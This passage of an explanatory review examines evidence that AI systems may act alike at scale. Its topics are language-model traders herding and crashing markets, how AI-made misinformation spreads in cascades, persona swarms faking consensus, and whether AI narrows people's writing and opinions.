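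The professionals herded in only 5% to 6% of decisions, so these figures make them look more prone to herding than they were. More often, they declined to trade or traded against the market. The language models never herded in either version.

That was partly a mistake. In one example, most earlier traders had bought and the price had risen to 62. With a bad signal, Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. It had ignored the earlier trades, which raised the asset's expected value to 83 even with the bad signal, so it should have bought. Hansen and Lee then prompted the models explicitly to make the most profitable decisions. The results for the version in which herding can pay were:

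| | Professionals | Language models | Language models told to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Could have profited from herding | 40% | 37% | 82% |

The models' average expected payoff roughly quadrupled. Trading firms want profit, so the last column may be a better guide to real AI traders than the headline result. This kind of herding uses real information and often moves the price closer to the asset's true value. But if the first few traders are wrong, the rest follow them.

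The models also had trouble with signals that went against convention. They followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad. This fell to 51% when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, and the models got both signals backwards in a quarter of decisions. All four models are now well behind the best current ones, and Hansen and Lee caution that their findings may not hold for later models.

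### When every trader reads the same news

Traders who rely on their own signals act differently only if their signals differ. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, but real AI traders may all read the same news, so they could all sell at once even if each ignored what the others were doing.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its fair value, then compared what remained. These remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models, as with the errors on benchmark questions. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

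As with the panel of nine AI judges, this correlation limits the benefit of averaging over more models. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of about 0.010 for an average, however many models it includes. Averaging eight independent models would have brought the variance below 0.003.

However, the remainders include sensible responses to price trends and analysts' opinions as well as errors, and good traders might well share those responses. The link with capability is also based on 21 pairs from only seven models. One unusual model would affect six of those pairs, so the statistical test probably overstates how certain the link is.

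Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed traders run by a language model with others who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders rose, because the AI traders acted alike and were right.

Next, every AI trader saw eight comments per round, all claiming that the fair-value figure was 25% to 30% too high and telling traders to use a lower one. When all the traders were AI, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of purely random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had always traded in the right direction when the comments were neutral, now did so only 42% of the time.

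This is a common cause, since the false comments reached every trader directly. The simulation shows that AI traders can be misled together, but not that they are easier to mislead than people. The random traders were unaffected only because they read nothing, and human traders might have believed the comments too. The simulation also did not directly test the claim in the paper's title. Each market contained only one language model, so the results could not reflect correlation between different models, and three models are too few to establish that more capable ones do more damage.

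### Theories of a similarity threshold

Qiu and Han (2026) argue in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* that regulators could miss the danger if they look only at what AI traders predict. Two systems may make different forecasts in calm markets even though they pick out the same features of the data and overlook the same warning signs. In a crisis, their forecasts could suddenly converge.

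Calm markets could also lead these systems to take more risk. In a simplified version of Qiu and Han's trading rule, without trading costs, a trader's position is proportional to the expected return divided by the square of volatility. If volatility halves, the position quadruples. If volatility then returns to its old level, the trader has to sell three-quarters of the position, and similar traders sell at about the same time.

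Qiu and Han propose that the risk of a crash rises sharply once AI trading systems pass a threshold of similarity, and that markets would reach this threshold before the systems became identical. They prove that systems that represent the market in similar ways can differ only to a limited extent in their forecasts, but the threshold is a hypothesis. They describe simulations that could test it but report no results. In their policy advice, they nevertheless treat the threshold as established.

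Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, raise another possibility, that agents' actions could become correlated without any shared shock if the agents defer to one another more under stress. Hansen and Lee's experiment shows that suitable instructions can make language models follow others, but it doesn't show that stress does. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers in their model and leave fitting it to real markets for future work.

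### Project Logos and other simulated markets

Other simulations give reasons to doubt that AI traders would reliably calm markets. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that language models trade with human-like biases that produce familiar market-wide patterns, and that changing their prompts can make the market more stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) finds that markets with such agents can behave in so many ways that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) states that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

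The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are partners in Project Logos. The project simulates a market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) explains that the partners want to see how the models interpret information, divide up their money and respond to limits over time. They also plan to study what makes the models' decisions correlated, whether stress amplifies the correlation, and which interventions help.

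The rule-based managers serve as a null model. If they sell together as often as the language models do, the cause may be the market's design or the risk limits both groups face. If only the language models sell together, the models themselves are a more likely cause. In June 2026 BIS described the project as ongoing and gave no results.

### The flash crash and trading halts

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Ross and colleagues put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion and present the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting in unison. The study they cite, by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, supports this only in part. It attributes the selling pressure to one large automated programme that sold stock-index futures. High-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, but they held positions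 too briefly to absorb such large sales.

Kirilenko and colleagues could establish this because they had a record of every trade and the account behind it. Researchers who later reproduced the crash in simulations already knew what had happened. Their simulations can show that a mechanism could cause such a crash, but not that the same models would have predicted it the day before. Experiments with AI traders are at an earlier stage, since there has been no crash caused by language models for researchers to explain.

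The fall in the futures market ended after an automatic five-second pause, according to the American regulators' report on the crash. Breeden suggests that AI trading may need similar safeguards, such as market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that limit or stop trading when faulty models cause a meltdown. Anand and colleagues also favour trading halts, partly because a halt can work without anyone knowing what kind of AI is trading.

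Neither their experiments nor those of Ross and colleagues tested a trading halt, but the mechanisms they found suggest that its effect would vary. In 2010, a pause gave buyers time to return. A pause would do little to stop Q-learners that had learned in training to leave the market, because they would still try to leave when trading resumed. Traders misled by a false report would need a correction as well as a pause. A switch that stopped only AI traders could make matters worse if they were buying while everyone else sold.

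### What market data could show

Trading records can provide evidence of herding by AI that prices alone cannot, since prices also fall when many people independently react to bad news. *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (Aldridge, 2026) shows how to use a strategy's trades and the prices it faced to determine whether it tends to buy as prices rise and sell as they fall. Such a strategy needs others to take the opposite side of its trades. In Aldridge's model, when strategies are perfectly correlated, the harm grows with the square of their number, so ten of them do 100 times as much harm as one. The method does not require access to a strategy's code, but it does not show whether an AI or a person made the decisions.

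Qiu and Han suggest measuring how one-sided a group's trading is by dividing its net purchases or sales by its total trading. If 80 AI funds each sell one share and 20 each buy one, the result is 60/100, or 0.6. Regulators would have to calculate this separately for AI traders, because every sale has a buyer and the result for the whole market is always zero. They would also need to compare it with the figure for human traders in the same assets at the same time, because 0.6 would be poor evidence of AI herding if human fund managers also scored 0.6.

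To make that comparison, regulators would need to know which accounts use AI and which model each one runs. Anand and colleagues recommend collecting data on the types of AI that traders use. With such records, regulators could treat a provider's model update as a natural experiment. If funds that use the model started selling together right after the update, while similar funds that use other models did not, the shared model would be a more likely explanation than market news, which would have reached both groups. The trade times could then show whether the model's users had all reacted directly or some had followed others.

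## Does AI-made misinformation spread in cascades?

A false story can reach a million people either through a single post from an account with a million followers or through long chains of reposts. The single broadcast is a common cause, like the faulty CrowdStrike update, while a chain of reposts is contagion. People who warn of an epidemic of AI-made misinformation usually mean contagion, and researchers can check how well that description fits by using records of how posts spread online.

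### Broadcasts and chains

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) tracked links to news stories, videos, images and petitions across Twitter for a year from July 2011. Users posted about 622 million different items, about 1.2 billion times in total. For each post, the researchers looked for an earlier post of the same item by someone the user followed. If they found one, they joined the two posts, building a tree of posts. Otherwise, the post became the root of a new tree. They estimate that they identified the right source about 95% of the time.

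They distinguished broadcasts from chains by measuring each tree's "structural virality", the average distance between all pairs of people in it. If 100 people repost directly from one account, nearly every pair is two steps apart and the score is 1.98. If the same 101 people form a single chain, the score is 34.

Most trees hardly grew. The average tree contained 1.3 posts, and only one in 4,000 reached 100. An average size of 1.3 implies that R was about 0.23, by the formula 1/(1 − R). Posts spread even less far than this R suggests. If R were 0.23 at every step, about 5% of posts would be two or more steps from the root, but only about 1% were.

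The few large trees grew mostly through large broadcasts. For images and videos, even trees of 10,000 posts or more had a median score below 3. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, roughly the score of a branching tree three to four generations deep. News stories scored about 3 in trees of 100 posts and just under 8 in the largest. On Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, very large cascades also grow mainly by broadcast, according to *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020). But among Twitter trees of similar size, Goel and colleagues found structures ranging from almost pure broadcasts to a branching tree with long chains and a score of 34.

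They also simulated a simple contagion on an artificial network of 25 million people, a few of whom had enormous followings. When each post led to about 0.5 reposts on average (R = 0.5), the simulation produced large cascades roughly as often as Twitter did. A post can therefore spread widely with R well below 1 if a popular account reposts it. The simulation did not reproduce the variety of shapes among real cascades.

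R was also below 1 in newer data. Luo, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*, analysed Weibo posts from 2018 about a talent show, a film and a killing in self-defence. Weibo's records contained the complete chains of reposts, so the researchers did not have to guess them. Each repost led to between 0.18 and 0.25 further reposts on average. In later generations the average rose to between 0.57 and 0.75, probably because only the most appealing posts lasted that long. Neither this study nor the Twitter one examined false stories separately.

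### Why false news reached more people

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared about 126,000 Twitter cascades of stories from 2006 to 2017 that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. The top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

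The people who spread false stories had fewer followers, so popular accounts did not explain the gap. After allowing for differences between the accounts that first posted the stories, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally, so they did not explain the gap either. Because fact-checkers might choose unusual stories, three students judged another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical.

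False cascades also had longer chains and higher structural virality. False news might spread by a different process, or the shapes might differ only because false cascades were larger, since larger cascades tend to be deeper whatever their content. To test this, Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). Almost all the differences in shape between true and false news disappeared, although those between petitions, videos, images and news remained.

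Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explains why this would happen if true and false stories spread by the same simple contagion and differed only in R. In a very large population where anyone can infect anyone, the next event is a new infection with probability R/(1 + R) and a recovery with probability 1/(1 + R). Any tree of four people requires three infections and four recoveries. Its probability therefore contains the factor

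(R/(1 + R))³ × (1/(1 + R))⁴,

whether the four people form a chain or all caught the infection from one person. A higher R changes how often trees of four occur, but among those trees the share of chains stays the same.

False stories still reached more people in the reanalysis, so the main finding of the 2018 study holds. But platforms can't use long chains of reposts as a warning sign of falsehood, because true stories that become equally popular have them too. Restraining the most popular accounts would slow true and false news alike. Ugander suggested reducing the infectiousness of false stories instead, according to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021). In earlier psychology experiments, encouraging people to think about accuracy before sharing reduced the sharing of false news but not of true news.

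Cascade sizes are also more reliable evidence than cascade shapes. Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original post, so researchers have to infer the path it took. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt more than 40,000 of the cascades from the 2018 study under different assumptions about whom people had retweeted from. For cascades of around 100 people or more, less than a fifth of the links found in either of two versions appeared in both. The number of retweets stayed the same because it does not depend on the path.

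The original method assumed that people retweet only from accounts they follow. DeVerna and colleagues point out that about half the posts in X's "For you" feed now come from accounts the user does not follow. When a recommendation algorithm shows one post to a million people, the post spreads more like a broadcast than a contagion, even if nobody involved has many followers.

### AI-made posts on X and Reddit

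The studies of Twitter and Weibo used posts from before the spread of modern AI image and text generators. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Users had corrected all of them through Community Notes, a system that publishes a note only if people with differing views rate it as helpful. The researchers used a language model to identify the notes that described the content as AI-generated. By this count, 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) contained AI-generated content.

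The AI-made posts were significantly more likely to go viral than the other misleading posts, although they tended to come from smaller accounts. They were also more often entertaining, and a language model rated them as less believable and less harmful. An absurd picture shared as a joke may spread widely without misleading many people.

The sample probably misses AI-made posts that nobody shared, because users are more likely to write notes on posts that many people see. Posts that nobody recognised as AI-made, which may include the most convincing fakes, count as ordinary misinformation. The AI-made posts were also more likely to contain images (54%, compared with 43% of the others) and videos (33%, compared with 26%). Some of the AI-made posts' popularity may therefore come from their format or subject rather than the use of AI.

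*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) draws on over 150,000 pairs of posts and notes about misleading images and videos on X. Users are slower to report AI-made media, but they agree more about it once someone has identified it. Slower reporting gives a false image more time to spread before readers see a correction.

*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) studied how misleading and AI-made images spread through reposts in five Reddit communities. Its method almost perfectly distinguished cascades that spread widely from those that did not, scoring 0.998 where guessing would score 0.5. But the method used measures of spread already under way, including how soon the first repost came and how many communities an image had reached, so the high score does not show that AI images are especially likely to spread.

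### Personas that fake a consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that counting AI-made posts could miss. A "swarm" is a group of AI-run accounts that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate with one another, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these accounts in many communities. Each would express the same view in its own style, so readers would think that many independent people agreed.

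A fake consensus would matter most for views that spread by complex contagion, meaning that people adopt them only after several of their contacts express them. Suppose someone follows ten accounts and adopts a view once three of them express it. One fake account alone would not persuade that person, but three would, even with no real supporters. If that person's followers have the same threshold and each follows two of the fake accounts, the new convert is the third account needed to persuade them. A small group of fake accounts in one community could therefore start a cascade where the same number of scattered accounts would not.

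Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional. Their main historical example is Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes some of that operation's limits, such as the cost of employing people to write posts. They add that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which those measurements would not capture.

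*On the Influence of Twitter Trolls during the 2016 US Presidential Election* (2019) deletes the troll accounts from 88,714 sharing trees. Some trees broke apart, leaving 95,539 smaller ones, so a few trolls had connected groups that would otherwise have been separate. But the distribution of structural virality did not change. The deletion does not show whether other people would have passed the posts on without the trolls.

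In a later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and AI systems to come first. In one state-backed campaign they cite, the use of AI coincided with the publication of more articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. This is good evidence that AI can make propaganda easier to produce without making it less credible, but not that more people read or shared it.

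### A simulation of coordinated accounts

In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) simulated how fake accounts might affect a social network, in work that Truong and colleagues later extended. In the simulation, each account's feed holds a limited number of posts. At each step, an account either posts something new or reposts an item from its feed, and more appealing items are more likely to be reposted. The appeal of a person's post matches its quality, but fake accounts produce worthless posts that can be just as appealing as people's posts, or more so.

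The average quality of posts fell sharply once people followed about 1% of the fake accounts. Beyond that point, making the fake posts more appealing did little further damage. Surprisingly, targeting popular users added little harm at realistic rates of new posts when the fakes had infiltrated only a small part of the network. It reduced the harm when they had infiltrated much of the network, because the worthless posts piled up in popular users' feeds and left other people's feeds cleaner.

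Lou and colleagues gave their artificial network popular hubs and tight clusters, as in real social networks, but they assumed values for the two most important settings instead of measuring them. They tried values from 0.1% to 100% for the share of fake accounts that a person follows, and from 1 to 10 for the deceptive appeal of fake posts. A platform also cannot apply the 1% threshold directly, because its meaning depends on the number of fake accounts. A person who follows 1% of them follows one account if there are 100, but 100 accounts if there are 10,000.

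They compared the simulation with real data. At low settings, worthless and good posts were equally popular, as in some earlier data from Facebook and Twitter. At higher settings, worthless posts did better, as false stories did in the study by Vosoughi and colleagues. Because the model can match either result, neither match is strong evidence for the model. It also tracks what appears in people's feeds, not what they believe. Its most useful contribution is to show that platforms should measure how many real people follow coordinated accounts and how much of their feeds those accounts fill.

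### Supply, demand and attention

Sceptics doubt that misinformation was ever limited by a shortage of false stories. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that such stories were already plentiful before generative AI, and that demand and attention limit how many people consume them. Budak and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that most people see little false content and that exposure is concentrated in a small minority, many of whom seek it out. Exposure to Russia's 2016 influence operation was similarly concentrated.

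Suppose a person reads 100 posts a day, two of them false, and AI doubles the number of false posts on the platform. If the feed is a random sample of everything on the platform, the person will now see about four false posts a day. If the two false posts came from a website that the person visits for that kind of story, the number may stay at two, with AI-written stories replacing those written by people. The simulation by Lou and colleagues also limits users' attention, but they choose from whatever reaches their feeds, so large numbers of worthless posts crowd out better ones. Both sides agree that attention is scarce but disagree about whether people's preferences or the available supply determine what fills it.

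Misinformation can do harm even when average exposure is low. Budak and colleagues themselves see the greatest risk among the people who consume the most of it, since even a small group can commit violence or refuse vaccines. The sceptical argument also applies less well to personas that join ordinary communities, because members would encounter them without looking for false stories.

Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supports the sceptics about the quantity of AI-made misinformation. Schroeder and colleagues note that deepfakes appeared in campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. But Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. The 7.3% that Drolsbach and colleagues found on X covers all subjects, including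 entertainment, over two years. Both figures count only content that someone recognised as AI-made, and neither measures how many votes that content changed. Both also predate the US midterms of November 2026, by which time image and video generators had improved considerably.

Experiments on persuasion give more reason for concern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with the models changed people's opinions, and the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But the participants had agreed to take part, so demand and attention were not obstacles. A propagandist would first have to get people to talk to the chatbot.

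Persuasion of this kind doesn't need a cascade. A popular chatbot that favoured one party could act as a common cause, influencing millions of users directly even if none of them repeated what it told them. It would raise R only if the people it persuaded then persuaded others.

### More posts or more infectious posts

AI could increase the spread of misinformation by making false posts cheaper to produce, which would raise the number of original posts (seeds). It could also make each post more infectious, which would raise R. The expected total is the number of seeds divided by 1 − R, as with the ten companies that shared a faulty AI model. The table starts from 1,000 seeds and compares doubling their number with raising R by 10%.

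| R | Total posts from 1,000 seeds | With twice as many seeds | With R 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1,300 | 2,600 | 1,340 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,220 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Doubling the seeds always doubles the total. A 10% rise in R more than doubles it only if R is already above about 0.83. The averages measured on Twitter and Weibo are far below that, so for typical posts the number of seeds matters more. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Even if AI made a typical post 70% more infectious, R would rise only from 0.23 to 0.39 and the total by about a quarter. To bring R to 1, AI would have to make the post more than four times as infectious.

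Even when the average R is low, a few posts may have an R close to 1, and a small increase in their appeal could make them spread much further. How far a post spreads also depends on who posts it. Luo and colleagues found that original posts attract far more reposts than reposts do, so it makes sense to treat the first step separately. If an original post attracts F direct reposts on average, the expected total number of reposts is F/(1 − R). With R at 0.2, a post from a popular account with an F of 10 leads to 12.5 reposts. A post from an unknown account with an F of 0.01 leads to 0.0125, so it would take 1,000 such posts to match one from the popular account.

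Being able to produce misinformation cheaply is therefore most useful to someone who already has an audience, or who uses a platform whose algorithm shows people posts from accounts they have never heard of. The formula also assumes that seeds do not affect one another. If they compete for the same attention, doubling the number of seeds will less than double the total. But doubling it may more than double the total if people need to hear a claim from several sources before they repeat it. Coordinated personas could therefore be more dangerous than the same number of separate posts.

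None of these studies measured AI's effect on R. A platform could, because R is the average number of views a repost receives multiplied by the chance that a viewer reposts. With 150 views and a 0.15% chance, R is about 0.23. If an AI-made image raised the chance to 0.2%, R would be 0.3. To test whether it does, researchers could show randomly chosen users the same claim with either an AI-made image or an ordinary one and count the reposts per view. Martin and colleagues found that single cascades are hard to predict, but this experiment would need only averages over many thousands of views. The platform would also have to give both versions the same ranking. Otherwise, a difference in R might come from the algorithm giving one version more views rather than from people being more willing to share it.

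## Does AI narrow what people write and believe?

People who all consult the same few AI models can become more alike without copying one another, because the models influence them all. The worry is that this will lead to homogenization, a fall in the variety of what a population writes, believes or decides.

"Narrow" can refer to four claims that writers often confuse. AI models may give similar answers, people who use them may write more alike, people's opinions may converge, and the knowledge a society shares may decay. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the next. Ten students who ask a chatbot for an essay topic may all get the same suggestion, but their essays will be alike only if they use it. Even then, they may disagree about the topic.

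### How a shared source speeds up convergence

In the averaging model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Suppose two communities start at 80 and 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and everyone gives 90% of the weight to their own community and 10% to the other. After one round they are at 74 and 26. The gap shrinks by a fifth each round, from 60 points to about 6 after ten rounds, and both communities approach 50.

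Now suppose everyone also consults one AI model that always answers 70. They give it 20% of the weight and divide the other 80% as before. The gap shrinks by 36% a round and is below one point after ten rounds. Shrinking it to any given size takes half as many rounds as it did without the AI. Both communities end up at 70, although their average was 50 before they consulted the AI. The speed depends on how much weight people give the AI, not on what it answers.

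This result assumes that nobody stays attached to their original view. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) applies a similar model to writing style, but lets each writer keep a preferred style. If each person always gives 80% of the weight to their own preference and 20% to the AI, a gap of 60 between two people's preferred styles shrinks to 48 in their writing and stays there. Retraining the AI on what people write changes the style it pulls everyone towards, but if everyone conforms to the same degree, it doesn't change the differences between them.

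In bounded-confidence models, such as Deffuant's, a shared source influences only people whose opinions are close enough to its own. With a limit of 20 points, camps at 20 and 80 would both ignore an AI that answers 50. Someone at 35 can be influenced by both the AI and the lower camp. If that person moves halfway towards the AI, to 42.5, the lower camp can no longer influence them. A moderate source that everyone hears could therefore create a third camp in the middle instead of a consensus.

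People's beliefs also converge when they learn the truth. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Some ways of weighting its training data reliably improve what people learn across a broad range of settings, but only if the AI updates slowly enough. Several AIs that each learn from local or specialised data improve learning in every setting, and replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one subject.

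These models show only what could happen. Whether it is happening depends on how similar AI systems' answers are and how much weight people give them.

### Do models give the same answers?

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests people had made to chatbots and had each model they tested answer every request 50 times. To compare answers, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and computed how similar the embeddings were. A score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

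In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, while random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the last comparison is far too easy to beat because most random pairs answer different requests. A blurb for an invented religion and an essay on atmospheric oxygen have little in common, whoever writes them. The researchers propose a stricter null model that uses pairs of answers to the *same* request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

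Pairs of answers that gave different ideas to the same question had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. When Jiang and colleagues used a setting meant to increase the variety of the models' answers, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. Answering the same question therefore explains much of the apparent similarity, but not all of it.

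The remaining evidence shows that models repeat ideas. People would repeat some ideas too, and neither group has a sample of human answers to compare against. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. Jiang and colleagues, in the current version of their paper, call the random pairs a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline".

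The two groups also disagree about the paper's main example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and saw two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues took answers from 43 models, which the original team had shared, and used an AI model to label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%, alongside many rarer comparisons. This corrects the two-cluster description, but the answers still varied little.

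Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the remedy proposed by Jiang and colleagues, who argue that developers need to address the problem in training, partly because users should not have to. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different instructions helped without any retraining. When they told models to write as a poet known for avoiding clichés, one measure of the spread of embeddings more than tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 34%. Better instructions clearly change the wording and make the most common idea less dominant, but they may not add many new ideas.

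*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids the dispute over embeddings by asking models for a single word. Parikh gave 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 requests such as "Name a tree", mostly eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same second answer. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

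Word frequency alone does not explain how often the models gave their favourite answer. The favourite averaged 63% of the answers in a category, but would have averaged 12% if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often people use each word. Most importantly, Parikh found that the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that overlapped with earlier surveys.

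This is the clearest evidence that models are less varied than the people who use them, although naming a tree is very different from writing an essay. It also gives some support to Jiang and colleagues' claim about training, because in three families of open models, the largest shift towards the common answers came when developers trained the models on examples of good responses.

### Do people's texts grow alike?

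In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from an AI model. According to the summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), the ideas made individual stories better but also more similar to one another.

Each writer gained while the collection lost variety, much as a shared hiring algorithm could leave both of Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms worse off. Thejaswi and colleagues show that writers who choose how much to conform can conform more than is good for the group, because part of the harm falls on other people when a distinctive style disappears.

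*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies of ordinary writing that also found declining variety, in this case of style, on Reddit, in scientific writing and in peer-reviewed journals. The review covers college application essays too, but one of its main findings there is that essays *written by* language models vary less and resemble those of affluent applicants. This finding applies to students' writing only to the extent that students submit what a model wrote.

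*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looks for traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts. The traces are weaker in abstracts written since language models became common. When the researchers had one language model rewrite all the abstracts, the traces weakened by more than they had between the two periods. They treat this as an upper bound on AI's effect, since not all researchers use AI and those who do rarely have it rewrite a whole abstract.

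Comparing two periods cannot show how much of the change AI caused. The mix of authors may have changed, and some people may have picked up the style of AI text by reading it. The experiments partly address this by showing that AI help can make texts more alike. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that AI is already narrowing written style.

This evidence shows much less about ideas. A study of 880,000 texts, also summarised in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found that language models made the texts more uniform and less complex but left their core content the same. Not every loss of variety is harmful, since reviewers may judge a scientist more fairly when their English no longer reveals a foreign education. But in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, cited in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), AI help moved writers from different cultures towards Western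 conventions, so the common style is not neutral.

### Do people's opinions converge?

Talking to an AI model can change people's minds. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed political questions or AI policy with one of six language models. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on politics and 1.30 on AI policy.

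Opinions can shift in this way without converging. If two people at 3 and 7 both move up by one point, they are still four points apart. If each moves one point towards the other, the gap halves. The average size of the change is the same in both cases, so a study of convergence has to measure the spread of opinions before and after.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied 30 decision tasks and found that people's decisions became more alike after they talked to a chatbot. An AI that flatters its users and agrees with them might be expected to push people further apart by reinforcing the views they started with, and more than 80% of the experts surveyed had predicted a different result from the one found. Participants' beliefs about what *other* people would choose also converged, but the effect was small (0.11 standard deviations). This study is the most direct evidence that AI narrows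 people's judgements.

Simulations differ on where opinions would converge. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a language model instructed to be neutral drew simulated groups away from extreme views. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), simulated people and an AI influenced each other for 200 rounds and converged on extreme views, near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI has a different role in each study, and neither result comes from real people.

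GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini make similar forecasting errors, so people who rely on any of them could start to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for this effect outside the laboratory, using 179 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The questions were all open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The study compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023.

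The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts. But both tend to move towards the truth as news comes in, so the study also accounted for how far each forecast had been from the actual outcome. After that adjustment, the crowd moved towards the models' forecasts by an estimated 0.023 of the gap between them (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073). If the models' forecast was 20 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd would have moved up by about an extra half a point, or about 1.5 points at the top of the interval.

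The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and would have needed about 500 questions to have a good chance. It was also an early test, because forecasters in early 2023 had only had ChatGPT for a few months, whereas the AI forecasts came from 2024 models. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and they had much less reason than most people to defer to a chatbot because their combined forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of any of the three models.

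Another limitation, more important for homogenization, is that the study tracked the crowd's median forecast, which can stay the same while individual forecasts become more alike. A median of 60% could come from forecasts spread between 20% and 90% or from forecasts that are all 60%. Data on individual forecasters would show whether their disagreements had narrowed.

Before ChatGPT, the crowd's pattern of errors across the study's five subject areas already had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' pattern. The models may therefore have learned human biases from their training data, though this explanation is only tentative because it rests on five subject areas. If it is right, similar errors in people and AI are poor evidence that people copied the AI.

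### Models that learn from their own output

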